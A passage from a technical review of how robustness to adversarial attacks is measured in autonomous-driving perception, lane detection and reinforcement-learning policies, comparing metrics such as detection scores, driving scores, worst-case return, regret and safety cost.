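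Shen and colleagues simulated three STOP-sign attacks at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, under three weather and three lighting conditions. Two of the attacks never caused a violation. The third, ShapeShifter, caused violations only at 10 mph, although it hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m. The detector processed images of the altered sign in the order in which the car encountered them, so it could miss the sign in several consecutive frames. The test is therefore a useful check on the random deletions in the later study.

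The attack worked only at low speed because of the tracker. If the system processes 20 frames per second and its tracker deletes a sign after 40 misses in a row, like the research tracker above, a car at 10 mph takes about 45 frames to cover 10 m, just enough for the tracker to drop the sign. At 15 mph, the car covers the same distance in about 30 frames, which is too few.

Simulated images differ from real ones, so the team compared the detector's output in the simulator with its output in 20 real drives past a ShapeShifter sign. The average correlation was 0.75. This is high enough to take the simulation seriously, but the comparison covers only one attack and only the detector. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, is an author of both STOP-sign studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

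### Collisions with near-perfect perception

Component scores can also overstate safety. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for detector outputs that score very well but still make the planner crash the car.

They measured perception mainly with the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it places them. A perfect detector scores 1. Let y be the true scene over time, ŷ the scene as the planner receives it and m(ŷ, y) the score. Let r be a number that falls below zero when the resulting drive breaks a rule, which here means a collision. The search looks for

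the highest m(ŷ, y) for which r < 0.

The method starts by removing one vehicle at a time from the planner's input to find those whose absence leads to a collision. It then shortens each gap in detection as far as possible. Finally, it makes small random changes, such as restoring a detection in a slightly wrong position, and keeps those that raise the score while the car still crashes.

The search succeeded in all five traffic situations, which involved two planners:

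| Situation | Missed detections | Average position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 of 682 | under 0.01 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection and a few centimetres of position error were enough to cause a collision. Most of the crash-causing sequences scored higher than BEVFusion, a leading detector, did on 99% of the real recorded scenes the team tested. The score is an average over all objects and frames, so one miss in 390 barely lowers it, whenever the miss occurs. But a planner about to turn across traffic depends on perceiving one particular car correctly in a few frames. The search concentrated its errors on that car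 and those frames, and barely altered vehicles not involved in the collision. It also exploited the tracker by shifting a car's position gradually over successive frames.

It is much less clear how likely such errors are in practice. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any situation. They also found that small random changes to a crash-causing sequence of errors usually prevented the crash, so these sequences occupy small, isolated regions among the possible errors. The individual sequences were fairly likely under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, but the risk depends on the combined probability of all the sequences that cause a crash, which nobody can compute.

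The experiment also has no attacker in the usual sense. The team changed the detector's output directly and did not show that a sticker or a laser could produce the same changes. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the metric than about the threat. A safety case that rests on a detection score of 0.98 has a gap whether an attacker or chance causes the errors.

### Lane detection and where the car goes

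If detection scores are a poor guide to driving, one remedy is to include driving performance in the score. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) does this for models that find lane markings. Cars with automated lane centring use these models to steer.

The standard benchmark measures accuracy by checking points along each lane line. A point counts as correct if the model places it within 20 pixels of the true line. Points near the car get the same weight as points far ahead, although the near ones matter more for steering. The lines of neighbouring lanes also get the same weight as those of the car's own lane. Lines that are slightly off to one side but parallel to the road can lower a model's score, even though a car could follow them safely.

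The first of the two new metrics is the End-to-End Lateral Deviation (E2E-LD), the largest distance between the car and the centre of its lane during a short closed-loop drive:

E2E-LD = max |Lₜ − Cₜ| for t ≤ T_E

Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time t, Cₜ is the lane centre at that point, and T_E is the length of the drive, which Sato and Chen set to 20 frames, or one second. At each step the model detects the lane lines, a controller from the driver-assistance program OpenPilot chooses a steering angle, and a simple motion model moves the car. The simulation then warps the recorded image to show the road from the new position.

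Running this loop is too slow for use during training, so the second metric approximates it from a single frame. The Per-Frame Simulated Lateral Deviation (PSLD) lets the model steer for one step and then has the controller follow the true lane centre:

PSLD = (1/T_p) · max |L̃ₜ − Cₜ| for 1 ≤ t ≤ T_p

L̃ₜ is the simulated position, and T_p was 10 frames. The metric estimates how far off course the model's output on a single frame would send the car.

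Sato and Chen attacked four lane detectors in 100 one-second scenes by adding a patch, 3.6 m wide and 36 m long, to the road ahead. They calculated each correlation separately for each model, across the scenes. These are the results under attack:

| Model | Accuracy | E2E-LD | PSLD | Correlation of accuracy with E2E-LD | Correlation of PSLD with E2E-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.68 | 0.48 m | 0.58 m | −0.13 | 0.96 |
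| UltraFast | 0.60 | 0.58 m | 0.62 m | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.59 | 0.38 m | 0.42 m | −0.27 | 0.97 |
| LaneATT | 0.51 | 0.72 m | 0.80 m | 0.08 | 0.95 |

SCNN has the highest accuracy, but the car stays closest to the lane centre with PolyLaneNet. Within each model, accuracy is a poor predictor of how far the attack pushes the car in a given scene. The strongest of the four correlations is −0.27, so accuracy accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in deviation.

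Without an attack, accuracy and E2E-LD had correlations between −0.57 and −0.65. Since a smaller deviation is better, this means that the car stayed closer to the centre in scenes where the model was more accurate, so the two measures moderately agree. Sato and Chen, who emphasise these results more than those under attack, instead read the negative correlations as a conflict between the benchmark and good driving, and suggest that some improvements in accuracy may have made driving worse. The case for a driving-based metric is therefore strongest under attack, where the agreement between the two measures almost disappears.

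Differences in accuracy between models had little effect on deviation in the unattacked scenes. PolyLaneNet's accuracy was 0.78 and SCNN's was 0.93, but their deviations were nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.21 m.

PSLD's high correlations also call for some caution. Under attack, the frames for PSLD came from the simulated drive, which the attack had already pushed off course, so PSLD probably included some of the deviation that E2E-LD measures. Without an attack, the frames came from the original human drives, and the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. The published PSLD values under attack are also larger than the E2E-LD values, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that divides by ten, though a constant scaling error wouldn't affect the correlations.

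The ranking of the models can also change with further training. After more training on scenes from the same source as the test, SCNN deviated slightly less under attack than PolyLaneNet (0.52 against 0.54 m), although accuracy was still a poor guide to deviation. The test lasts only one second, and none of the average deviations reaches 0.9 m in that time, the distance at which a car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.6 m lane would reach the line. The averages don't show whether the car would recover or keep drifting.

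### Driving scores and what they combine

Lateral deviation measures only one kind of bad driving. Tests in CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, usually report a broader driving score. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to test Transfuser and Interfuser, two systems that go from sensor data to driving commands without a separate detector and tracker. These systems have no component ASR to report, so tests have to measure how they drive.

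As in Bench2Drive, the driving score is route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty. This version adds coefficients for hitting a fixed object (0.65) and running a STOP sign (0.8) to those for hitting a pedestrian (0.5), hitting a vehicle (0.6) and running a red light (0.7). Route completion stops counting when the car gets stuck or runs out of time.

Sahu and colleagues attacked the cameras but no other sensors. One attack blurs the images, as sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can do. Another adds faint patterns that make detectors register objects that aren't there, and a third adds coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference. The attacker could not query the driving systems or see inside them. Each attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second).

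Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring every eleventh frame still reduced Transfuser's to 36. These are large effects, but the scores alone don't show what happened on the road. The paper's main results give P but not the infractions behind it, although the five coefficients make it possible to work them out. A penalty of 0.42, for example, can only be 0.6 × 0.7, one collision with a vehicle and one red light. The last column of this table comes from such calculations:

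| System and attack | Route completed | Penalty | Driving score | Infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser, no attack | 74.24% | 1.0 | 74.24 | none |
| Interfuser, blur, every 11th frame | 100% | 0.7 | 70.0 | one red light |
| Transfuser, medium stripes, every frame | 69.89% | 1.0 | 69.89 | none |
| Interfuser, stronger ghost objects, every frame | 100% | 0.5 | 50.0 | one pedestrian hit |
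| Interfuser, stronger ghost objects, every 11th frame | 100% | 0.42 | 42.0 | one vehicle hit, one red light |
| Transfuser, blur, every 11th frame | 100% | 0.36 | 36.0 | two vehicles hit |
| Interfuser, stronger ghost objects, every 4th frame | 100% | 0.35 | 35.0 | one pedestrian hit, one red light |

A car that ran a red light but finished its route can score about 70, and so can one that broke no rules but didn't finish. A car that hit a pedestrian scored 50, while one that hit another vehicle and ran a red light scored 42, though few people would consider the first drive better.

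Runs with similar scores near zero can differ even more. With its images blurred in every frame, Transfuser covered 65% of the route and committed at least nine infractions, for a score of 0.13. With severe stripes in every frame, it left its lane and got stuck after about 3 m of the route, with no scored infractions, for a score of 0.26. An operator would much prefer the second failure, because the car only needs towing, while the first may injure several people.

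The product also doesn't distinguish excessive caution from dangerous driving. Interfuser has a safety controller that limits risky commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with the system's smaller losses under attack. But the same caution made the unattacked car stop needlessly until it ran out of time, which is why its clean score was only 74. In three attacked runs it scored 100. The attacks can hardly have improved its driving, so its clean score is a poor baseline for measuring their effect.

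Chance probably explains much of this. All the tests used one 1,130 m route, and the penalties are exact products of the coefficients, which suggests a single run for each setting. With medium stripes, Transfuser scored 70 when the attack affected every frame, 100 for every fourth frame and 22 for every eleventh. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be due to chance in a single run, but the order of the milder attacks could easily change on another route.

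The study also measured the average distance from the lane centre. When blur affected every fourth frame, Transfuser's average distance fell to 0.13 m, from 0.23 m without an attack, but it hit a pedestrian and two vehicles on that drive.

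## Return under attack in sequential decisions

Driving scores apply only to driving, but any policy trained by reinforcement learning, whether it moves a robot or plays a game, can be measured by its return, the total reward it collects. The return under attack is the return the policy achieves while an adversary interferes.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues gave this idea its usual mathematical form in 2020 by adding an adversary to the Markov decision process. The adversary chooses another state, ν(s), for the policy to act on while the true state remains s, as with the false GPS reading.

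The full description is (S, A, B, R, p, γ), where only B is new. B(s) is the set of states that the adversary may show when the true state is s, so it plays the role of the perturbation budget. It might contain every state in which no sensor reading is off by more than ε. The value of a policy π that starts in state s and faces the adversary ν is

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

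Without an attack, the equation is the same except that the policy receives s instead of ν(s). The strongest adversary picks the ν(s) in B(s) that minimises the right-hand side. If the policy is fixed and the environment is small and fully known, a tester can repeat this minimisation over all states until the values converge to the worst-case return.

"Robust reinforcement learning" sometimes means a different problem, in which the adversary changes the world itself, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. Attackers may also want something other than a low return. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists forcing the system into a chosen state as a separate goal. For example, a thief who redirects a delivery robot to his own address may hardly lower its return.

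The best policy without an attack can be the worst under attack. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary always shows the best clean policy a state that leads it to choose the wrong action, so the policy collects no reward. A policy that acts at random still collects some reward because its actions don't depend on the state it is shown. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no policy is best under attack from every starting state, because protecting the return from one state can lower it from another. A reported return under attack therefore depends on where the episodes start.

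A policy can have such weaknesses even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave an agent an exact table of the best move for every cell of a small grid. An adversary that could shift the agent's perceived position by one cell made it step into a trap repeatedly. A policy that also remembered its past observations and moves avoided almost all of the harm. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) give another example, in which two routes home earn the same clean return but one passes so close to a bomb that a small error is fatal.

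### Changed actions and lost reward

For a policy, the closest equivalent of an attack success rate (ASR) is the share of steps at which the attack changes the action. Like an error count, this share is a poor guide to the damage. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard in 100 steps and earns an undiscounted reward of 1 per step. At every step it can pass an obstacle on the left or right. Both sides are equally good except at step 5, where the left side leads down a stairwell and ends the episode. An attack that flips the robot's choice at 60 steps, but not at step 5, leaves the return at 100, while an attack that flips only the choice at step 5 reduces it to 5.

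*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar contrast in simulated highway driving, using an attacker that waits for promising moments. Against a policy trained with RADIAL, a defence that tries to keep actions stable, the attacker changed the action in only 5% of its attempts, yet the score fell from about 22 to 4.2. Against the paper's own defence, RAD-CHT, it changed the action in 60% of its attempts, but the score was still 20.1.

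The RADIAL figure is hard to interpret, though. If the attacker made six attempts per episode, at most about 30% of episodes contained a changed action, and those episodes must have averaged about −37 to bring the overall score down to 4.2. The figures also come from an "example set" of runs, so they are more useful as an illustration than as an estimate.

A stricter measure is the action certification rate, the share of steps at which a tester can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RADIAL, measured it for three defended policies on the video game Pong. The rates were 100%, 89% and 76%, but all three policies won 21–0 under an attack with the same budget. The paper also warns of the opposite case, in which one changed action early in an episode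 puts the agent on a completely different course.

If the policy's actions are stable enough, its return is safe. Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest loss of value is at most αD, where D is the largest change that a perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities (as a total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1) and

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max.

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 R_max. But every return lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no policy can lose more than 200 R_max. The guarantee is therefore informative only when D is below about 1%.

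Attacking steps one at a time is a more direct way to find the ones that matter. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024) alter what an agent sees at one step of a simulated strategy game. If the agent's action changes, they run the rest of the episode without further attacks and compare it with the original episode on outcomes chosen in advance, such as who won or how many steps incurred a penalty. This method requires a simulation for every attack that changes an action, and it can't find individually harmless attacks that cause severe damage in combination. Testing chains of attacks would make the amount of computation grow exponentially.

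### Clean return, return under attack and relative degradation

Let N be the clean return and W the return under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, summarise the two as the relative degradation

(W − N)/N.

A value of −0.5 means that the attack cost half of the return, and a value below −1 means that the return became negative.

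They compared two kinds of training on four simulated robots, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. Standard training maximises the clean return. Worst-case training maximises the return against the strongest adversary it can find. Li and colleagues then ran six attacks on each policy, and W in this table is the lowest of the six average returns:

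| Robot | Training | N | W | (W − N)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | standard | 3081 | 79 | −0.974 |
| Hopper | worst-case | 2101 | 1001 | −0.524 |
| Walker2d | standard | 4662 | 336 | −0.928 |
| Walker2d | worst-case | 2095 | 1270 | −0.394 |
| HalfCheetah | standard | 5048 | −213 | −1.042 |
| HalfCheetah | worst-case | 1412 | 1079 | −0.236 |
| Ant | standard | 5381 | −3107 | −1.577 |
| Ant | worst-case | 1709 | 1648 | −0.036 |

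(The paper prints −0.034 in the last row, but the returns give −0.036.)

Under the strongest attack, the standard HalfCheetah policy had a negative return, while the worst-case-trained policy kept about three quarters of its clean return. But worst-case training also reduced the clean return by 72%, because the search for a robust policy tends to get stuck at poor ones. Under weaker attacks, the standard policy still collected 4463 with random noise and 3281 with an attack guided by estimates of how good each action is, both more than twice what the worst-case-trained policy collected with no attack. Which policy is better therefore depends partly on how often strong attacks occur.

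Relative degradation can also rank a policy above one that collects more reward both with and without an attack. Li and colleagues' BAR-PPO, which trains against a milder adversary, had a clean return of 5024 on Ant and a lowest return under attack of 2825, a relative degradation of −0.438. Plain worst-case training scored far better, at −0.036, although it collected much less reward in both conditions.

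The −0.036 is also uncertain. Returns on Ant had a standard deviation of around 600 across episodes, so the measured difference of 61 points between N and W over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 120.

### Where the reward is zero

Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is better, but it can change which one has the smaller relative degradation. If an attack lowers one policy's return from 10 to 4 and another's from 100 to 50, they score −0.6 and −0.5, so the second looks more robust. If every return is 100 higher, the first falls from 110 to 104 and the second from 200 to 150. The scores are then −0.05 and −0.25, so the first looks more robust.

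Such constants occur in practice. In the usual version of Hopper, the robot earns 1 point for each step that it stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still would collect about 1,000 points, close to the 1,001 that the worst-case-trained policy collected under its strongest attack. If that policy kept the robot upright to the end both with and without the attack, removing this bonus would leave about 1,101 points without the attack and 1 point with it. The relative degradation would then be −0.999 instead of −0.524. The attack may have stopped the robot from moving forward, which isn't apparent from the published figure.

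The formula also gives the wrong sign when returns are negative. Many control tasks define reward as minus the cost, so a good policy might have a return of −100. If an attack lowers this to −150, the formula gives +0.5, as if the attack had helped. The simplest remedy is to report N and W themselves, along with the return of a policy that does nothing.

### The worst of the attacks tried

Like a measured adversarial accuracy, the W in the table is only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it. Some of the six attacks were weak. For example, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack picks the observation that changes the policy's action the most. On Walker2d, it lowered the standard policy's return by 3%, from 4662 to 4507, while the strongest attack lowered it by 93%.

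An attack can even raise the return. On Hopper, the attack guided by action-value estimates raised the return of the worst-case-trained policy from 2101 to 3156, too large a rise to be chance. The attacker had misjudged which observations would do harm, and the policy was far enough from optimal that false observations improved its behaviour. Oikarinen and colleagues saw smaller rises in several video games. They point out that their attack only tries to change the agent's actions, and the new actions may be better. A tester who used only such an attack might conclude that the policy was immune.

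Stronger tests train the attacker. For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, because the policy and the world together form an environment for the adversary to learn in. At each step the adversary:

1. sees the true state s
2. chooses a perturbation and adds it to s, within the budget
3. receives −r, where r is the reward that the policy earned with its action.

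A learned adversary trains by running many episodes against the policy, without access to its internals, and can learn to set up failures that take many steps. Zhang and colleagues tested one in 2021 on a standard HalfCheetah policy with a clean return of 7117. Random noise lowered the return to 5486 and the MAD attack lowered it to 1836. The strongest earlier attack lowered it to 489, with the robot nearly stationary. The learned adversary lowered it to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

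Li and colleagues used six attacks, two of which were learned adversaries. Without those two, the lowest return of the standard Ant policy would have been 1097 instead of −3107, and its relative degradation −0.80 instead of −1.58. The more damaging of the two learned adversaries varied from robot to robot.

A learned adversary may still not find the worst case, because its training can get stuck, so the 2021 study reported the lowest return over hundreds of adversaries with different settings. It also trained 21 agents for each method and reported the one with median robustness, because the same method can produce policies of very different quality. The standard HalfCheetah policies in the two studies had clean returns of 7117 and 5048, so figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the robot, budget and training method are nominally the same.

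### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed an estimate of the worst-case return that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It uses methods that compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a network's outputs for all inputs within the budget. The Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) is the result of the following procedure:

1. At the current state, compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's score for each action.
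2. List every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. An attacker might be able to make the policy choose any of these, but no others.
3. Take the listed action that the network itself scores lowest without an attack.
4. Add the reward and repeat from the next state until the episode ends.

For example, suppose the network's score can range from 5 to 8 for braking, 4 to 6 for steering left and 1 to 3 for steering right. The highest lower bound is 5, which braking and steering left can reach but steering right can't. If steering left has a lower unperturbed score than braking, the procedure selects steering left.

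An exhaustive search would follow every listed action at every step. With two listed actions at each of 80 steps, that is 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴. GWC follows only one sequence, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the episode's length.

GWC requires discrete actions, the network's weights, and an environment to run the episode in. Loose bounds let the list include actions that no real perturbation could cause, which makes the estimate too low. The greedy choice can make it too high, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest total return and the network's scores may be wrong. GWC is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true worst-case return.

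Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with the exhaustive search on the first 80 frames of the game Freeway. The two agreed on every episode for three of the five budgets, and on 37 of 40 episodes for the other two. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy in a short stretch of one simple game.

GWC has been most useful as a warning that an attack may be too weak. An undefended Pong policy won 21–0 under an ordinary attack, while its GWC was −21, a complete defeat. Either the attack was too weak or the bounds were too loose. The same kind of attack with a larger budget reduced the policy's score to −17.85, which gives some support to the first explanation. In RoadRunner, a defended policy scored 44,445 under an actual attack, below its GWC of 45,770. This would be impossible if GWC were the exact worst case, but the gap is within sampling error.

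Liang and colleagues removed two of the restrictions. They train a second network to estimate how much reward the policy will collect if an attacker interferes at every later step. For an action a in state s, its target is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · min Q(s′, a′),

averaged over the possible next states s′. The minimum covers every action a′ that an attacker could induce in s′. Unlike GWC, this estimate takes later attacks into account when it ranks actions, and it also works for continuous actions such as steering angles. It can learn from experience the agent has already collected, so it needs no extra episodes. However, its accuracy depends on how well the second network has learned.

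### Regret

Belaire and colleagues define regret as the difference between what a policy collects without and with an adversary. Against the strongest adversary, this is

regret = N − W.

In much of decision theory, regret instead means the gap between a policy and the best available policy. Under the definition used here, a minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret over all adversaries is smallest.

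Regret, the clean return N minus the worst-case return W, stays the same when a constant is added to every return, so it avoids the problem with the zero point. But minimising regret can still select the worse policy. Suppose policy A has N = 100 and W = 60, while policy B has N = 50 and W = 45. A has the higher return in both conditions, but B has the lower regret, at 5 against 40. A robot that never moves has zero regret. Regret therefore only makes sense alongside a requirement on the clean return.

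Belaire and colleagues were aware of this and, for one of their methods, added a step that weighs the expected return against regret. Their methods also don't minimise regret itself, since that would require a search over all adversaries. They use an approximation:

C(z) = R(z, π(z)) − min R(s, π(z)) + γ · E[C(z′)].

Here z is what the agent sees, z′ is what it sees next, and the minimum covers every true state s that an attacker could disguise as z. At each step, the formula adds how much less immediate reward the chosen action would bring if the agent were being deceived. Training with this formula doesn't require an adversary. But the formula can miss a wrong action that only reduces reward several steps later. It also provides little guidance when immediate rewards are mostly alike, which is how Belaire and colleagues explain the weaker results of one of their methods, RAD-DRN, on Pong.

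On the highway task, they tested each policy with a learned adversary that shifted the perceived position of a nearby vehicle, and with a gradient attack. The last three policies in this table use their approximation of regret:

| Policy | Clean score | Learned adversary | Gradient attack | Regret (larger of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 28.55 | 2.42 | 14.97 | 26.13 |
| WocaR (Liang and colleagues) | 21.49 | 6.15 | 6.19 | 15.34 |
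| RAD-DRN | 24.85 | 22.65 | 18.80 | 6.05 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 20.02 | 0.99 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.83 | 21.10 | 21.48 | 0.73 |

Against the learned adversary alone, RAD-DRN ranks first on worst-case return and RAD-PPO ranks first on regret. With both attacks, RAD-CHT ranks first on both measures. The choice of attacks matters at least as much here as the choice between regret and worst-case return.

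The gains on the simulated robots were smaller. On HalfCheetah, RAD-PPO's return fell from 4426 to 4022 under the stronger of two attacks, while RADIAL's fell from 4724 to 3911. Neither attack was a learned adversary, the type that did the most damage to standard policies in the other studies, so it is unclear whether RAD-PPO's advantage of about 100 points would hold against one.

### Time to failure

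All these measures count the lost reward, but not how long the attacker had to interfere. Ilahi and colleagues describe a metric called time to failure, the number of consecutive states that an attacker must perturb to make the policy fail completely. Two policies might both lose 90% of their return, one after a single false reading and the other only if the attacker controls its sensors for a minute. The second attack is much harder to carry out and easier to notice.

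Papers use similar names for different quantities. In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the average time-to-failure measures how many steps the agent takes before failing, whether or not the attacker interfered at each one. An attack that needs one perturbation but causes a crash 200 steps later would have a time-to-failure of more than 200 by this definition, but only 1 if the metric counted just the perturbed steps.

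Attacking a few well-chosen steps is often enough to reduce the return sharply. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained an adversary to choose both when and how to attack. The adversary did this by attacking 1 step on Hopper, 3 on Walker2d and 5 on HalfCheetah. A step in these simulations lasts about 4 milliseconds, so five steps take about 20 milliseconds. On Pong, the learned adversary needed 3 steps. A method that used knowledge of the game needed 2, and an older method that used a simple rule to choose when to attack needed 6. The measured time to failure, like W, depends on the attacker, and a better attacker may need fewer steps.

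In simulated driving, an attack in *Less is More* (2024) was effective when it perturbed about 10% of the steps in an episode. The paper capped the number of attacked steps during training, but the adversary usually stayed far below the cap, and raising the cap didn't reliably make it attack more often.

*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) reports both regret and the number of perturbations. Adversaries trained against three policies caused average regrets of 488 to 491, out of a possible 492, with 7 to 9 perturbations per episode. Regret alone barely distinguishes the three policies, but defeating the one trained with A2C took about a quarter more perturbations than defeating the one trained with DQN (8.71 against 6.95). Most of the perturbations came in the first steps of an episode, contrary to an earlier assumption that attacks work best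 near the end. This may be partly because the attacked episodes ended early, leaving few later steps to attack.

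## Separate measures for safety violations, task success and recovery

An attack can make a policy more dangerous without lowering its return. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for fast deliveries and must stay below 2 m/s near people. If an attacker halves its speed reading, the robot drives at up to 4 m/s near people, delivers more parcels and collects more reward, so relative degradation would show an improvement.

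Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a violation occurs only partly helps, because a safe run and a dangerous one can still end up with the same total, as with driving scores.

### Reward and cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and violations apart. Besides the reward, the environment charges a cost whenever the agent breaks a safety rule. Let V_r(π) be the expected return of policy π and V_c(π) its expected total cost. Training looks for

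the highest V_r(π) for which V_c(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the cost limit. Common methods maximise V_r − λ(V_c − κ) and raise the weight λ for as long as the cost exceeds the limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, measure an adversary ν by two differences:

effectiveness = V_c(π under ν) − V_c(π)
stealthiness = V_r(π under ν) − V_r(π)

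An attack is effective if it raises the cost and stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward, because an operator who watches the reward might notice a drop. An operator who also monitors speed or distance could still notice a stealthy attack.

The two measures are linked. The best policy within the cost limit by definition earns the highest return possible within that limit, so an attack that raises its return must push its cost over the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore designed one attack that maximises the victim's reward, alongside another that maximises its cost.

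They tested both on a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for circling clockwise and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone smaller than the circle. The team trained five policies per task with a standard constrained method and ran each for 50 episodes. These are the averages under the reward-maximising attack:

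| Task | Reward, clean | Reward, attacked | Cost, clean | Cost, attacked | Stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 | +64 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 79 | +13 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 | +11 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 | +46 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 | −151 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 | −585 |

In four of the six tasks, the attack raised both cost and reward. On Car-Run, a tester who looked only at reward would conclude that the attack had improved the policy by 11%. On Drone-Circle, however, an attack meant to maximise reward reduced it by 83%, possibly because the attacker chooses each false observation as if it were the last and so can misjudge the effect of a long series.

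The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, by contrast, lowered the reward but was poor at raising the cost, perhaps because a robot that performs badly also stays away from the dangerous regions. On Car-Circle, the attack was less effective than random noise.

The cost measure can also reach a ceiling. On Car-Run, two attacks, each run on two differently trained policies, produced costs between 183.8 and 184.1, probably because the car was breaking a rule at nearly every step. If the cost is only a count of steps with a violation, a cost of 184 doesn't show whether the car was slightly or far over the speed limit.

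### Defences under two measures

Keeping the measures apart can reverse a comparison of defences. On Ant-Run, Liu and colleagues compared an undefended policy with one trained to keep its actions stable under small changes in observation, and with two trained directly against their attacks:

| Training | Clean reward | Reward, attacked | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 703 | 714 | 121 |
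| Stable actions | 700 | 724 | 123 |
| Against the cost-maximising attack | 615 | 676 | 5.3 |
| Against the reward-maximising attack | 596 | 679 | 1.6 |

The policy with stable actions earns more reward than both attack-trained policies, with and without an attack. But under attack, its cost is at least 20 times theirs and no lower than the undefended policy's.

Judging policies by cost alone would favor those that avoid safety violations but fail at the task. On Drone-Run, drones trained with one method had zero cost under every attack in the main results, but their clean reward was 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended policy. Liu and colleagues count such policies as failures and exclude any whose clean reward is below 30% of the undefended policy's. The exclusion is sensible, though the 30% threshold is arbitrary.

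They also derive a limit on the extra cost that a single false observation can cause:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε · C · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, ε is the perturbation budget, C is the largest cost of one step and p is the highest probability that any action leads to an unsafe state next. They argue that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states because p appears in the formula. That is good advice, but the formula gives it little support, because with γ = 0.99 the second term is 99, while p is at most 1.

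### Later work on constrained policies

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that an attack can lower total cost by ending the episode early, because total cost equals the violation rate per step times the number of steps. A robot that breaks a rule on 10% of 300 steps has a cost of 30, while one that breaks a rule on 15 of its first 20 steps and then crashes has a cost of 15. The paper therefore reports the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that end early alongside cost and reward.

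Their attacker needs much less access than Liu and colleagues' attackers, which use the victim's own estimates of future reward and cost. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to practise in. It uses these to learn what safe states look like and how actions change the state, and to train a stand-in for the victim's policy. It then searches for false observations that would lead the stand-in away from safe states and feeds them to the victim.

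The team tested this attack on five tasks with three budgets each. In 12 of the 15 settings, it did more damage than every other attack with the same access, and in 7 of those 12 it also beat attacks with inside knowledge. In their tests of defences, training for stable actions reduced the cost under attack, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with stronger, better-informed attackers, so a defence's cost score depends heavily on which attack is used to test it.

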